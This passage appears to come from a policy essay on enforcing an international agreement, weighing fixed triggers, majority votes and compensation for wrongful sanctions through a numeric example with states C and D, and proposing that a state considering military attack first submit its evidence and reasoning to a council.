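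The parties can use different approaches for different responses. Fixed triggers suit questions, inspections and short suspensions, because these happen often enough for the parties to learn from them and a mistake does limited damage. Longer sanctions could require a majority vote, with each member stating its estimate of the probability of a violation.

Compensation could bring C and D closer together. Suppose that any state that wrongly sanctioned another had to pay it 80. The cost to D of being wrongly sanctioned would fall from 120 to 40, which would lower its action probability from 75 to 50 percent. The cost to C of wrongly sanctioning another state would rise from 20 to 100, which would raise its action probability from 1 to about 5 percent. The gap would still be wide, but C would have a reason to check its evidence before making an accusation. An independent body would need to decide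 when an accusation had been wrong, because C would owe 80 if it admitted the error.

Money could not make up for a mistaken military attack, and a written threshold might not prevent one. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security. The parties could still require any state considering an attack to give the council its evidence, its estimate of the probability of a violation and its reasons for rejecting milder responses. In an emergency, the state might submit these only hours before attacking, but other governments would at least have a chance to point out an innocent explanation.
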